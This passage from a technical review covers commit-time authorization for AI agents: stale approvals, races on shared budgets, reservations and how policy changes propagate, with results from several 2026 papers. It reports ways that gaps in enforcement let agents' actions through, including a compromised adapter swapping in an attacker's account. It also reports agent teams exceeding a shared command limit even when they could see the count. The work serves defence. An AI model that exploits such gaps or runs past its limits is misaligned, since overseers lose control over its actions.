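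An agent's own actions can also make an approval out of date. In another task, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. LangChain on its own carried out the second write for all five models, while the protected version blocked it each time. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket and obtained a new approval. Fable resent the write and also obtained a new approval. Sonnet stopped after rereading the ticket, and Qwen kept grouping its calls and never completed the second change.

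Whether the second write should count as unauthorized is debatable, since the approver saw both changes and may have wanted both. The policy in this trial tied each approval to the whole version of the ticket, which also caused three or four refusals per model after someone changed a field that the agent had never read. Commit-time authorization doesn't require tying approval to the whole version. In a separate test with nine harmless changes, CommitGate allowed all nine actions when the claims covered only facts relevant to the effect, but blocked all nine when the claims used a counter for the whole service.

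### Delay and competition

CommitGate itself adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro found that its check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than that of a simpler authorizer using the same evidence, policy and reservations. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, so most of that time was spent on sending messages between services and saving records to disk. The complete path takes far longer than a check within one database, but the delay is still negligible compared with the length of an agent's turn.

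Competition for the same record lowers the success rate more. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at the same time, each with a valid reservation for the current version, 6.25% of the attempts succeeded. This is one in 16, because the first write changes the version and invalidates the other 15 reservations. With four workers, 25% succeeded. Longer reservations didn't help, because they were for a version that was already out of date. When each worker had its own ticket and the reservations lasted ten seconds, every attempt succeeded.

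Very short reservations cause a different failure, because they can expire before they are used. When all 16 workers on a desktop computer shared one client program, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so reservations lasting 100 milliseconds almost always expired. On cloud machines where each worker had its own client program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of writes to separate tickets succeeded with the same 100-millisecond limit. A company that wants revocation to take effect quickly therefore has to measure its own delays before choosing an expiry time.

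### Other designs for the same moment

Three other designs from August and September 2026 also tie permission to an exact action and check it again at the end. They differ mainly in when a revocation comes too late and in which facts they check.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) builds up authority in three stages. The system ties a checked request to the current session, then reserves one use and issues a credential for it, and then claims that credential at the component that can reach the outside service. At each stage, it rechecks the facts that may have changed. Before the action takes effect, the system confirms that the request is the approved one. If the approval depends on the outside service's data, that service must also enforce a condition, such as a version check.

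If the outside service can share a transaction with AID-Guard, a revocation can stop an action until the action takes effect. Otherwise, it can do so only until AID-Guard records the request as submitted. A later revocation blocks further authority but does not recall the request. Santos-Grueiro's reservations have a similar period in which revocation comes too late, but their expiry limits how long that period lasts.

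In one set of tests, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. But under the strictest setting, which required every action to match an exact approved list, agents' success on harmless tasks fell by 35 to 44 percentage points. Agents often work out the details of an action as they go, which makes it hard for a user to approve an exact list in advance.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) focuses on changes to a request on its way to the enforcing service. In its example, a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter then replaces that name with a bank account number. If a compromised adapter inserts an attacker's account, a permit issued afterwards will match the fraudulent payment. CONTINUITY therefore requires a trusted directory to sign a statement that the account belongs to merchant 9. It also links every such change to the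 original grant and rechecks the policy, revocation and expiry just before the action takes effect.

In Zheng and Yang's own tests, none of the 2,560 attacks on CONTINUITY succeeded, and it completed all 700 harmless tasks. A version that checked the request at the gateway and again at the end, but not the translation in between, let 65.6% of the attacks through. Zheng and Yang designed the attacks around the faults CONTINUITY addresses. The tests involved no language model, and the effects happened only in the computer's memory, where atomic steps are easy. The perfect score therefore shows that the program enforces its rules, but not how it would perform against attacks its designers didn't anticipate.

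*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes BSC-R, which issues a single-use code tied to the exact action and to selected facts about its authority. An early version also compared the authorization record's internal identifier, so it refused valid actions whenever a service recreated the record with the same meaning but a new identifier. The final version compares only what the record permits.

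Shu's own tests contained 4,403 invalid situations. BSC-R allowed none of them and kept all 5,899 valid ones. A check of the action alone let 60.5% of the invalid ones through, and a check of the authorization facts alone let 39.0% through. The results were much worse when Shu ran BSC-R on the CONTINUITY attacks:

| System | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|
| CONTINUITY | 0% |
| BSC-R | 25.0% |
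| "CommitGuard-faithful" reimplementation | 44.5% |
| Simpler baseline | 93.8% |

Santos-Grueiro responds to the 44.5% figure as a criticism of commit-time authorization by saying that the reimplementation uses a different policy and enforcing service, and that the attacks test additional conditions on where data came from and how programs translated it. This explanation is plausible, and Shu explains BSC-R's own failures in much the same way, saying that a check can't enforce a condition it doesn't include. But Santos-Grueiro doesn't report running CommitGate itself (Shu's paper uses the name CommitGuard) on these attacks with the extra conditions declared, so we don't know whether it would match CONTINUITY.

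Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's unmodified code on 15 cases and found it stricter than CommitGate in one way and looser in another. The table combines those runs with a reading of the other two papers. The AID-Guard entries are for the version with a shared transaction.

| Situation | Commit-time authorization | CONTINUITY | AID-Guard | BSC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner revokes the approval after an early check | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
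| The approval stands, but the ticket has moved from version 7 to 8 | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Not stated |
| The owner revokes the approval after a reservation or permit is issued | Allowed until expiry | Refused | Not stated | Not stated |
| One approval lapses and another is valid | Allowed | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated |

CONTINUITY can refuse in the third row because its enforcing service looks up revocations just before the action takes effect. In the test suite, the revocation records were in the same program's memory. If another company's approval service held them, the lookup would again be a separate check before the write.

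## How can two separately permitted actions break a policy together?

Commit-time authorization checks whether a single action has authority. An action can pass that check and still help break a policy when another permitted action draws on the same budget, stock or quota. *Access Control for Agentic AI* gives the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and so will make two between them. Limits on individual agents therefore don't enforce a limit on the whole task.

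### Nine credits out of ten

In Peng's example, a team may transfer at most 10 credits in 24 hours and has already transferred 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's.

| Step | What happens | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy engine checks agent A's request, finds that 9 + 1 is within the limit and returns "allow" | 9 |
| 2 | The engine checks agent B's request against the same total and returns "allow" | 9 |
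| 3 | A's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | B's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both answers were right when the engine gave them. At step 3, another action that the same policy had allowed made B's answer out of date, so step 4 is a stale authorization even though nobody edited a file or withdrew an approval. Refund limits, seat bookings, cloud quotas and checks for duplicate payments depend on shared facts in the same way.

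The race is easy to produce with real language models. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) had three sub-agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 simultaneously under a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. The program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three sub-agents passed the check before the program recorded any cost, and they spent 69 units in every one of 30 trials. When the program took a lock and reserved the money before each call, no trial exceeded the budget. Khan wrote the faulty program to demonstrate the race, and the trials were nearly identical, so they don't measure how often it happens. Khan also put 11 of 110 public reports about agents' costs in this category, though a second reader sorted many of the reports differently.

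Showing agents the current total doesn't reliably keep them within a shared limit. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gave a team of three GPT-6 Sol agents a joint limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded it in all five ordinary runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. Seeing the count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29. Timing didn't cause the overruns in the visible-count runs, since the agents had the right number and kept going. The team stayed within the limit in every run only when the surrounding software refused the 21st command. All five of those runs stopped at exactly 20, with no loss of average progress on the task.

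### Two accounts and one total

In the credit example, A's transfer changes Alice's account and B's changes Bob's, so a version check on either account would pass. Both transfers also add 1 to the team's total, but two additions don't conflict, and the database correctly records the total as 11.

The clash is between A's effect and B's permission. The policy engine used the total to decide on B's request, and A's transfer then changed it. Peng calls this a policy-induced conflict. If W(A) is the set of facts that A's effect writes, and R(B) is the set of facts that the policy reads to decide on B, the conflict exists whenever the two sets overlap:

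W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

In the example, both sets contain the team's total. The database can't detect this overlap if the application fetched the total beforehand and passed it to the policy engine with the request. The engine then decides outside any transaction, so the database has no record that B's transfer depended on the total.

### An order that explains every outcome

Peng uses this idea to define a condition for correctness, called policy-state serializability. Actions may overlap in time, but the outcome must match some order in which they ran one at a time, with the policy allowing each one just before it took effect. Let S₁ be the policy state before the first action in that order, S₂ the state before the next, and so on. P is the policy and E is the effect. In slightly simplified form, every action i must satisfy:

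decisionᵢ = P(requestᵢ, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Sᵢ, requestᵢ) if the decision is "allow", and Sᵢ if it is "deny"

The credit example has only two possible orders. If A goes first, the policy allows A at a total of 9, the total becomes 10, and the policy must deny B. If B goes first, the policy must deny A. No order allows both, so a run in which both transfers succeed fails the condition. A run in which only one succeeds meets it, because the condition doesn't specify which agent's transfer should succeed.

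The order also has to respect real time. If A's transfer finished before B's request began, A must come before B. Otherwise a system could decide B's request using an old total and justify the decision by placing B before A.

The order includes only finished actions. A request waiting for a person's approval isn't included until the system allows or denies it, so a system can satisfy the condition and still refuse an action that a manager has approved.

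### What a service has to declare

Two familiar methods already meet the condition. A global lock allows only one action at a time, from its check until it takes effect, so every team must wait for every other team. A programmer can instead write the rule into the transaction that moves the money. This affects only the records involved, but every policy change then requires editing the payment code.

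Peng built a prototype called MasuGate to keep the policy separate without losing this protection. The service behind each tool declares which facts a policy reads when it asks for a certain value, and which facts each action reads and writes. For a team called "research", the budget service declares that looking up the team's spending or its limit reads a fact named "team-budget:research", and that a transfer reads and writes the same fact. When a request arrives, MasuGate handles it in four steps:

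1. It uses the policy and the declarations to list every fact that the check or the transfer involves.
2. It locks those facts, waiting if another action has locked any of them.
3. It reads the current values and evaluates the policy.
4. If the policy allows the transfer, the service moves the money and updates the total in one database transaction, and MasuGate releases the locks.

In the credit example, B waits at step 2 until A has finished. MasuGate then reads a total of 10 and denies B. A transfer by another team doesn't have to wait, because it involves a different fact. The agent receives only the result, not a permission it could use later.

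MasuGate can make this list in advance because its policy rules can't contain loops or call arbitrary code, only look up registered values. For a 24-hour total, the service supplies the time, so an agent can't move the window by sending a false clock reading.

Peng proves that every finished run meets the condition if the declarations cover all the relevant facts and MasuGate protects those facts until the effect occurs. Leaving out a relevant fact allows the race again, while declaring too many facts is safe but makes some actions wait unnecessarily.

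### Fifty transfers and a queue

In the main test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that had room for 50. Peng connected the policy engine Cedar as described above, passing in the total as part of the request and making the transfer afterwards. This setup let through an average of 80.8 transfers over five runs. The global lock, the hand-written transaction and MasuGate each let through exactly 50.

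Cedar evaluated the rule correctly for the numbers it received. The fault was in the delay between its answer and the transfer, so another policy engine connected in the same way would probably fail too. A check that starts after the total has reached 50 returns "deny", so only transfers that have passed their check but not yet taken effect can push the total past 50. Adding agents or lengthening the delay increases the number of these transfers.

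Peng then measured speed with 32 clients, 16 separate budgets and enough money for every transfer. In the last column, each action includes an extra 10 milliseconds of work while its facts are locked. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the ratios Peng reports.

| Method | Transfers per second, no added work | Transfers per second, 10 ms of added work |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock | About 102 | 52.7 |
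| Hand-written transaction | 88.8 | About 93 |
| MasuGate | 88.9 | 86.4 |

The global lock does well only when each action is very short. Added work slows it sharply because the delays come one after another, while the other two methods let actions on different budgets run at the same time. The hand-written transaction seems to get faster with more work, which suggests that differences of a few transfers per second are noise. These speeds come from a Python prototype on one machine, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute numbers.

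Since hand-written transactions are at least as fast, the case for MasuGate depends on how easy policies are to change. Peng made five changes to the budget policy, such as adding a limit for each agent and replacing the 24-hour window with seven days. Both approaches required changing 22 lines. With MasuGate, 18 were in the policy text and 4 in the service's trusted code, while in the hand-written version all 22 were in the trusted code. The programs were tiny, so the comparison shows where the edits fall but not how much work a company would save.

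### Setting a quantity aside

When a wait is too long to hold a lock, a system can instead set aside only the amount that one transaction needs and leave the rest available to others, as O'Neil proposed in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986). O'Neil compares this to a company that moves the money for one deal into a special account so that its main account stays open for other business.

The database grants a reservation of this kind only if it can still honor every earlier one, whichever pending transactions go ahead and in whatever order. For a budget, this means treating every reserved amount as already spent. Suppose a team has a limit of 10 credits, has spent 4, and has reservations of 3 and 2 pending. The total could reach 9, so the database can reserve 1 more credit but refuses a request for 2, even though 2 would fit if someone later cancelled a pending reservation.

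O'Neil's method refuses such a request at once instead of making it wait. This avoids deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other forever. O'Neil expects few needless refusals, because a business usually has plenty of an item until shortly before it runs out, but names airline seats as an exception. Agents that work close to a spending limit all day could be another exception.

Recent agent systems use the same idea. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) reserves budget before the system issues an instruction, and credits O'Neil's method. *Agent libOS* (2026) separates a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects work that can't fit but holds nothing, while the reservation records the most that the work may use before it starts. Only the reservation would have stopped the sub-agents in Khan's trials.

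If the system doesn't know in advance how much of the budget an action will use, it has to reserve an estimated amount. Khan reserved 31 units for calls that used 23. With 60 units available, only one of the three sub-agents could make its call, although the budget could have covered two. Dividing the budget equally beforehand was worse, since each sub-agent received 20 units and none could make a call. Fixed shares worked better for Heng's team, which allotted 14 commands to the agent that did the work and 6 to the one that checked it. All five runs stayed within the limit. Fixed shares work when a designer can predict what each agent will need.

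The bookkeeping takes very little time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm an amount in one computer's memory. A ledger that has to survive crashes must also save each spend to disk, and machines that share a ledger must exchange messages.

### While a person decides

Human approval lengthens the same race to minutes or hours. In Peng's version of the credit example, A's transfer goes to a manager when the total is 9. B's transfer takes effect while the manager is deciding, so A's transfer would then bring the total to 11. O'Neil described the same problem for a clerk who tells a customer that an item is in stock, then finds that it is gone when the customer agrees to buy it.

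MasuGate can handle the wait in several ways:

- Recheck: it leaves the budget open and evaluates the policy again when the approval arrives.
- Hold: it keeps the whole budget closed to others until the manager decides.
- Reserve: it sets aside the amount requested, lets others use the rest, and immediately refuses anything that doesn't fit.

Peng compared these with a global lock held during the wait for approval. Sixty-four clients made transfers from up to 64 team budgets. A tenth of the transfers needed an approval that took one second, and other transfers competed for the same money. An approval loses its basis when the money it depended on is no longer available. The last three columns show how much unrelated work finished during the one-second wait.

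| Method | Approvals that lost their basis | Unrelated work finished, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Hold | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reserve | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

None of these methods allows overspending. Rechecking refuses the transfer when the money is gone, but this wastes the manager's approval. In the test, a competing transfer always went through first, so the 100% result doesn't predict how often approvals would fail in a real company.

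Holding and reserving saved every approval but let less unrelated work through once there were 16 or more teams. Most of the drop at 64 teams has a cause other than holding or reserving, since even rechecking finished only 18.0% there. Peng attributes the lower progress under holds and reservations to queues in the prototype and coordination with PostgreSQL. Reserving did better than holding partly because competing requests got an answer sooner. In a smaller test with one pending approval, MasuGate denied a competing transfer after about a second under a hold and immediately under a reservation.

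One second is very short for a human decision. In the earlier release example the manager took three hours, and reserving the money for that long would have kept it from other agents. If the manager then said no, MasuGate would have refused their requests unnecessarily. An expiry time limits how long the money stays reserved, but an approval that arrives after the expiry needs a recheck and may fail.

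Reservations also work only for things that can be divided, such as money, stock or quota. A customer's risk score can't be reserved. If a policy depends on that score, freezing it during the review would hide any change that should stop the payment, so it is better to recheck the score.

### A purchasing office without a language model

Peng also compared MasuGate with two existing products for governing agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a policy engine and a spending control called CostGuard. CostGuard is fairly new. In May 2026, Microsoft's *ADR 0012* (2026) still described a toolkit that measured the cost of tasks afterwards but did not enforce budgets. Omnigent, which Databricks describes as an open-source layer over agents such as Claude Code and Codex, has policies, including spending caps, that can depend on what has happened in a session.

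The comparison used a script instead of a language model. The script ran 256 purchases, pausing for 0.05 seconds in place of a model's reasoning and for one second when a purchase needed approval. Each purchase had to satisfy a daily cost limit, a team budget and a stock limit, and a fifth of them also had to satisfy an approval rule. Many purchases competed for a team budget with room for one more order and for a user's daily allowance with room for two more workflows.

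Peng used each product's own control for the daily cost. For team budgets, stock and approvals, the product ran its check before the database made the purchase, and nothing kept the facts from changing in between. The table shows averages over five runs.

| System | Purchases made | Purchases still justified when made | Stale authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
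| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate, recheck | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |
| MasuGate, reserve | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

CostGuard never let a user exceed the daily cost limit, because it checked the limit and charged the cost in one atomic step before the wait began. But the same runs overspent a team budget and oversold an item every time, because those decisions lacked this protection. Omnigent's runs broke all three limits.

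The comparison shows that a control can work perfectly for one shared fact and leave other shared facts unprotected. It doesn't rank the products, because Peng designed MasuGate, chose how to connect the other products and set the limits so that conflicts would be common. A company could put either product's decision inside a transaction and get different results.

The two MasuGate versions made the same number of purchases, but the one using reservations preserved an average of 13.8 approvals per run, compared with 4.4 for the one using rechecking. Rechecking probably preserved fewer because purchases that needed no approval used up the money and stock while the others were waiting.

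### Where the guarantee stops

MasuGate protects a budget only if every change to it goes through MasuGate. An administrator who edits the database directly, or an older program that spends from the same account, can change the total between the check and the transfer. Peng excludes such changes from the guarantee unless the service coordinates them under the same declarations.

The declarations also have to be right, and MasuGate can't fully verify them. It rejects a service that declares no facts for an action, but it can't detect when a list omits one. A control can also count the wrong thing. In an early test by Heng, a guard on the team's budget made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the limit applied to shell commands. The teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20.

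Services outside the company are harder still. A company can reserve money in its own budget before an agent books a flight, but it can't reserve the seat unless the airline offers holds. If a service can't give the protection a policy needs, Peng advises refusing the deployment or openly promising less. For an outside payment, Peng suggests reserving the budget, recording the intended payment, making the call, and spending or releasing the reservation once the result is known. MasuGate doesn't do this yet, and all the tests used a single PostgreSQL database, with rules that stayed fixed while actions were pending.

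## Which version of a policy governs an action already under way?

A release that waits three hours for a manager's approval may start under one version of the policy and take effect under another. This happened in OpenClaw when an operator tightened the policy while an action was in the queue. A company has to decide which version applies and get it to every gate in time. Distributing it can take anywhere from seconds to a day.

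### Rules, permissions and facts

People say "the policy changed" about three kinds of event, shown here for the release example.

| Change | In the release example | Where a company usually records it |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | A release now needs two approvers instead of one | A new policy version, which the policy engine loads |
| New permission records | The release manager leaves the group that may approve releases | A list of users, groups and grants, often in an identity service |
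| New facts | Someone declares a release freeze | The policy state that the rules read |

A company could stop releases in December by adding a rule, removing everyone from the group that can publish, or switching on a freeze that an existing rule already checks. These changes travel through different systems at different speeds. A gate that compares only policy versions would also miss the last two, because neither changes the text of the rules.

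### How long a change takes to reach the gate

A company that uses Open Policy Agent often runs many copies of the engine, each close to the program that uses its decisions. As Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains, each copy can download its rules and data from a central server in an archive called a bundle. In the example configuration, a copy waits 10 to 20 seconds between downloads. With long polling, the server holds each request open until it has an update, so updates arrive sooner. A copy enforces new rules as soon as it loads them, without a restart.

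Until every copy has the new bundle, two gates can give different answers to the same request. Open Policy Agent calls this "eventually consistent", meaning that all copies should end up with the same rules but don't all switch at the same time. If a new bundle fails its signature check, the engine keeps the old one and reports the failure. This is safer than running with no rules, but if nobody reads the reports, a gate could enforce outdated rules indefinitely.

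Open Policy Agent bundles can contain both rules and facts, so a new revision number doesn't show which of them changed. Smaller "delta" bundles update only facts. Open Policy Agent can save full bundles to disk for use after a restart, but it doesn't save deltas. If a delta added a release freeze and a copy of Open Policy Agent then restarted while it couldn't reach the server, it would load the last full bundle, which doesn't include the freeze.

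Permission records have similar delays. IAM is the AWS service that controls who may do what in an AWS account. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes to users, groups, roles and policies take time to become visible everywhere, because they have to travel between servers and regions and some servers keep cached copies. It gives no figure for the delay. *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says that changes in AWS's encryption-key service usually take less than a few seconds to spread, but sometimes take several minutes. IAM's delays may be different.

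AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it. That is easier for a new permission than for a withdrawn one, because a program can retry until a call succeeds. Withdrawing a permission requires every server to refuse, and one refused test call shows only that one server has received the change.

Many services accept an access token until it expires instead of looking up permissions for each request, so the token can still work after an administrator disables the account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes this gap in Microsoft's identity service. Revoking a user's sessions cancels the refresh tokens, but an access token that an attacker already holds keeps working for up to 90 minutes. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

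Instead, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system in which the identity service notifies other services of important changes:

1. An application gets an access token from Entra.
2. An administrator revokes the user's sessions, and Entra sends this news to services such as Exchange Online.
3. The application presents its token. The service finds the revocation and refuses the token, although it hasn't expired.
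4. The application returns to Entra, which checks everything again and asks the user to sign in.

Because a notice can now cancel a token early, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a notice failed to arrive, the token could stay usable much longer than before.

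The delays that Microsoft publishes depend heavily on what has changed.

| What changes | Time until services enforce it |
|---|---|
| The user's network address leaves the permitted range | Immediate |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator edits an access policy or a group's membership | Up to one day, reduced to two hours in some cases |

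A new rule can therefore take nearly 100 times as long to take effect as disabling an account. For urgent policy changes, Microsoft recommends also revoking affected users' sessions, which forces a fresh check. Even 15 minutes is a long time for an agent, enough for about 20 typical Claude Code turns.

Software also gets less protection than people do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the system covers programs only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft 365 and related services. It doesn't support managed identities, which Azure creates to let programs sign in without storing a password. Microsoft has introduced identities for AI agents, but a post on Microsoft's community site describes the access controls for them as very limited. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* lists the policies for agent identities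 as a public preview, so these limits may change.

Microsoft's system builds on an industry standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), whose messages report events such as a revoked session, a changed role or a higher risk level. None of them reports a new version of a policy, so a company needs another channel for that. The message definitions also set no deadline for delivery. A message can include both the time of the change and the time the message was issued, which lets the receiver measure part of the delay.

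Products that follow the standard may also support different messages. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance, but doesn't require a product to support all three.

### An old permission list on new content

A short delay can do more harm when the order of two changes matters. Google found this problem while building Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for services such as Calendar and Drive. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) call it the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*.

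| Time on March 2, 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a planning document. |
| 09:00:20 | At Alice's request, a colleague adds salary figures to the document. |
| 09:00:25 | Bob opens the document. The nearest server still has the permission list from 08:59 and shows Bob the salaries. |

Bob could already read the old text, so a 25-second delay in removing his access to it would have revealed nothing new. The harm comes from applying the 08:59 list to figures the colleague added at 09:00:20. Alice acted in a safe order, but the server didn't preserve that order.

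The problem also occurs when both changes are to permissions. Alice might remove Bob from a folder, and a colleague might then move in new documents, which inherit the folder's permissions. If a server applies the move before the removal, Bob can read the new documents.

Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a zookie. ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains that an application requests an authorization check when it saves new content. If Zanzibar allows the change, it returns a zookie that encodes the current time, and the application stores the zookie with the content. When someone later tries to view the content, the application sends the zookie with the check request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the zookie. In the example, the salary figures would have a zookie from 09:00:20, so a server with the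 08:59 list would need the newer list, which excludes Bob, before it could complete the check.

This takes less work than fetching the latest list for every request, because a nearby copy is often recent enough. But the zookie sets only a minimum freshness for the list. If Alice removes Carol at 09:10, a list from 09:05 can still meet that minimum, and a server using it could let Carol read the document. Zookies therefore prevent servers from applying old permissions to new content, but they don't make every revocation immediate.

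The same idea could work for rules. An approval could record the policy revision under which the manager gave it, and a gate with an older revision would have to update itself or refuse the action. Open Policy Agent already makes the revision of a policy bundle available to queries. This check would stop a gate from using revision 7 to carry out an action approved under revision 8, but it wouldn't reveal that the company had since published revision 9.

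### At the request, at the approval or at the effect

Suppose the company starts requiring two approvers while the release is pending. The agent made its request at 10:00:30, one manager approved it at 13:10:00, and the registry is due to publish at 13:10:07. The next table shows what happens if the new rule reaches every gate at noon or at 13:10:03, just after the approval. These outcomes are also invented.

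| Which version governs | New rule at noon | New rule at 13:10:03 |
|---|---|---|
| The one in force at the request | Published | Published |
| The one in force at the approval | Held for a second approver | Published |
| The one in force at the effect | Held for a second approver | Held for a second approver |
| The one in force at the request, for up to two hours | Held for a second approver | Held for a second approver |

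Applying the policy version in force when the request was made is predictable. People know from the start which approvals they need, and a rule change doesn't force them to repeat finished work. But a rule adopted after an accident doesn't affect requests already in the queue, and someone who expects a stricter rule could submit requests early to avoid it.

If the policy version in force at approval governs the action, the manager can judge the request against the current rules. This works well if the action follows within seconds. It works badly for an approved plan whose last step runs hours later, and worse for an "always allow" setting, which could keep outdated rules in force indefinitely.

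Applying the policy version in force when an action takes effect gives the company the most control, because a new ban stops everything that hasn't yet passed its commit point. But people may have to redo approvals that were valid when they gave them. A policy change can also stop a job after three of its five steps, even if finishing would be safer. And a mistaken edit to the policy affects all pending work at once.

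Pinning an old version for a limited time is a compromise that protects work that finishes promptly and requires a new decision under the current rules once the pin expires. The period is hard to choose because a pin that lasts minutes will expire during most human reviews, but one that lasts days delays urgent restrictions almost as much as having no expiry. A company that pins versions therefore needs a way to cancel a pin in an emergency.

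For irreversible effects, the best default is probably the policy version in force when the effect occurs, since the company can publish a delayed release later but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Pinning the action to the earlier version for a short time makes more sense if stopping halfway would do more damage than finishing under the old rules. To apply the version in force at the time of the effect, a service that uses Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization must also confirm which version is current in the same step as it checks the approval.

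Park and Sandhu's 2004 usage control model, UCON, deals with access that lasts for some time. Traditional access control decides once, before access begins, but UCON can also check during access and end it if a condition stops holding. Use can itself change the facts, for example by reducing a user's remaining credit. This model suits a video stream or an agent's session better than a payment, because after the payment's commit point there is no access left to end. If a check fails after an agent has issued five refunds, it can prevent a sixth but can't reverse those already issued.

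Other researchers accept that some information will always be out of date and limit how it is used. In 2008, Krishnan, Niu, Sandhu and Winsborough defined two "stale-safe" properties. The weak property allows an action if the user was authorized at the gate's last update, even if that update came before the request. The strong property requires an update between the request and the action to confirm the authorization. A copy of Open Policy Agent that downloads its rules every 10 to 20 seconds and answers requests in between offers something like the weak property. Neither property rules out a change between the last update and the action's effect.

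A similar question arises about program code in engines that run long business processes. Temporal, for example, recovers a process after a crash by running its code again and comparing the result with a recorded history. If a developer has changed the code since, the result may no longer match the history. Temporal therefore lets developers pin a running process to the version of the code it started with.

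This is a good reason to pin the code, but not the permission. If the developer wrote "one approver is enough" into the process, pinning the code also pins that rule. If the process queries a policy engine before each step, the old code can continue under the new rules.

### Checking data, evidence, policy and authority together

Policy services for agents usually evaluate rules when an agent makes a tool call. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy, for instance, applies Cedar rules at a gateway between agents and their tools. According to Peng, the spending controls in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and in Omnigent return a decision at the request or tool call.

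This kind of check works well for applying new rules to the next call, but the rules won't affect a call that has already passed unless the enforcing service checks it again. Open Policy Agent's documentation explains how a new bundle replaces an old one, but leaves the application to decide what to do with an "allow" it received under the old one.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose a way to check the rules, the facts and the permissions at one moment. In their example, an agent reads a company's inventory, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, then proposes an order. Any of these could change while the agent is reasoning. The proposed system works as follows:

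1. Trusted software records everything the agent reads, including the policy version.
2. When the agent proposes an order, the software seals the proposal together with these records and a list of the approvals and confirmations it requires.
3. A gate locks the relevant database records, including the one that identifies the current policy. Anyone who wants to change the policy has to wait until the gate has finished.
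4. For facts held elsewhere, the gate obtains a single-use promise from each service that the fact will stay the same until the database has saved the order.
5. The gate checks the proposal, then saves the order and a receipt in one transaction.

The checks in the last step can follow a strict or a compatible standard. The strict standard requires the policy and every recorded value to be the same as when the agent read them. The compatible standard accepts changes if the order still satisfies the current policy and current values taken together. The strict standard therefore has the main drawback of a version check, and the compatible standard has that of a predicate check.

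Under either standard, the gate rechecks which approvals the current policy requires and refuses the proposal if the list has changed. In the release example, if the policy now required two approvers, the release would need a new proposal, even if everything else was acceptable.

He and Yu also distinguish a document's content from its status. A supplier's certificate can have the same text after the issuer withdraws it, so a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has altered the text. Likewise, the signature on a policy stays valid after the company replaces the policy.

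Checking changes one at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent orders 50 units when the company has already committed to 20 and the limit is 100. If the commitments rise to 45, the total of 95 is still within the limit. If instead the limit falls to 80, the total of 70 is also within it. But if both changes happen, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80. A gate that checked each change separately, using the old value for the other, would wrongly allow the order.

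This example uses 50 units because He and Yu's numbers don't work. They use an order of 60, which would make the total 105 when the commitments rise, above even the original limit of 100. In their evaluation, they describe 60 + 45 ≤ 80 as true and count it as a success that the compatible version admitted the order in every run. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly call the inequality false. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but it weakens their claim that the prototype never admitted an invalid change.

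The other results fit the design. He and Yu ran 28 scripted situations 100 times each on a PostgreSQL prototype. When the policy changed after the agent had finished reasoning, ordinary transactions at PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level saved the outdated order every time, because they protect only data in the database and the policy was outside it. The strict version refused the order every time, and the compatible version rechecked it under the new policy.

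In a separate test with simulated purchasing agents, evidence or rules changed during 20% of the transactions. The strict version completed 80.1% of all transactions, and the compatible version completed 92.8%. This difference depends on how many of the changes were harmless, so it could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. The extra checks averaged 3.22 milliseconds.

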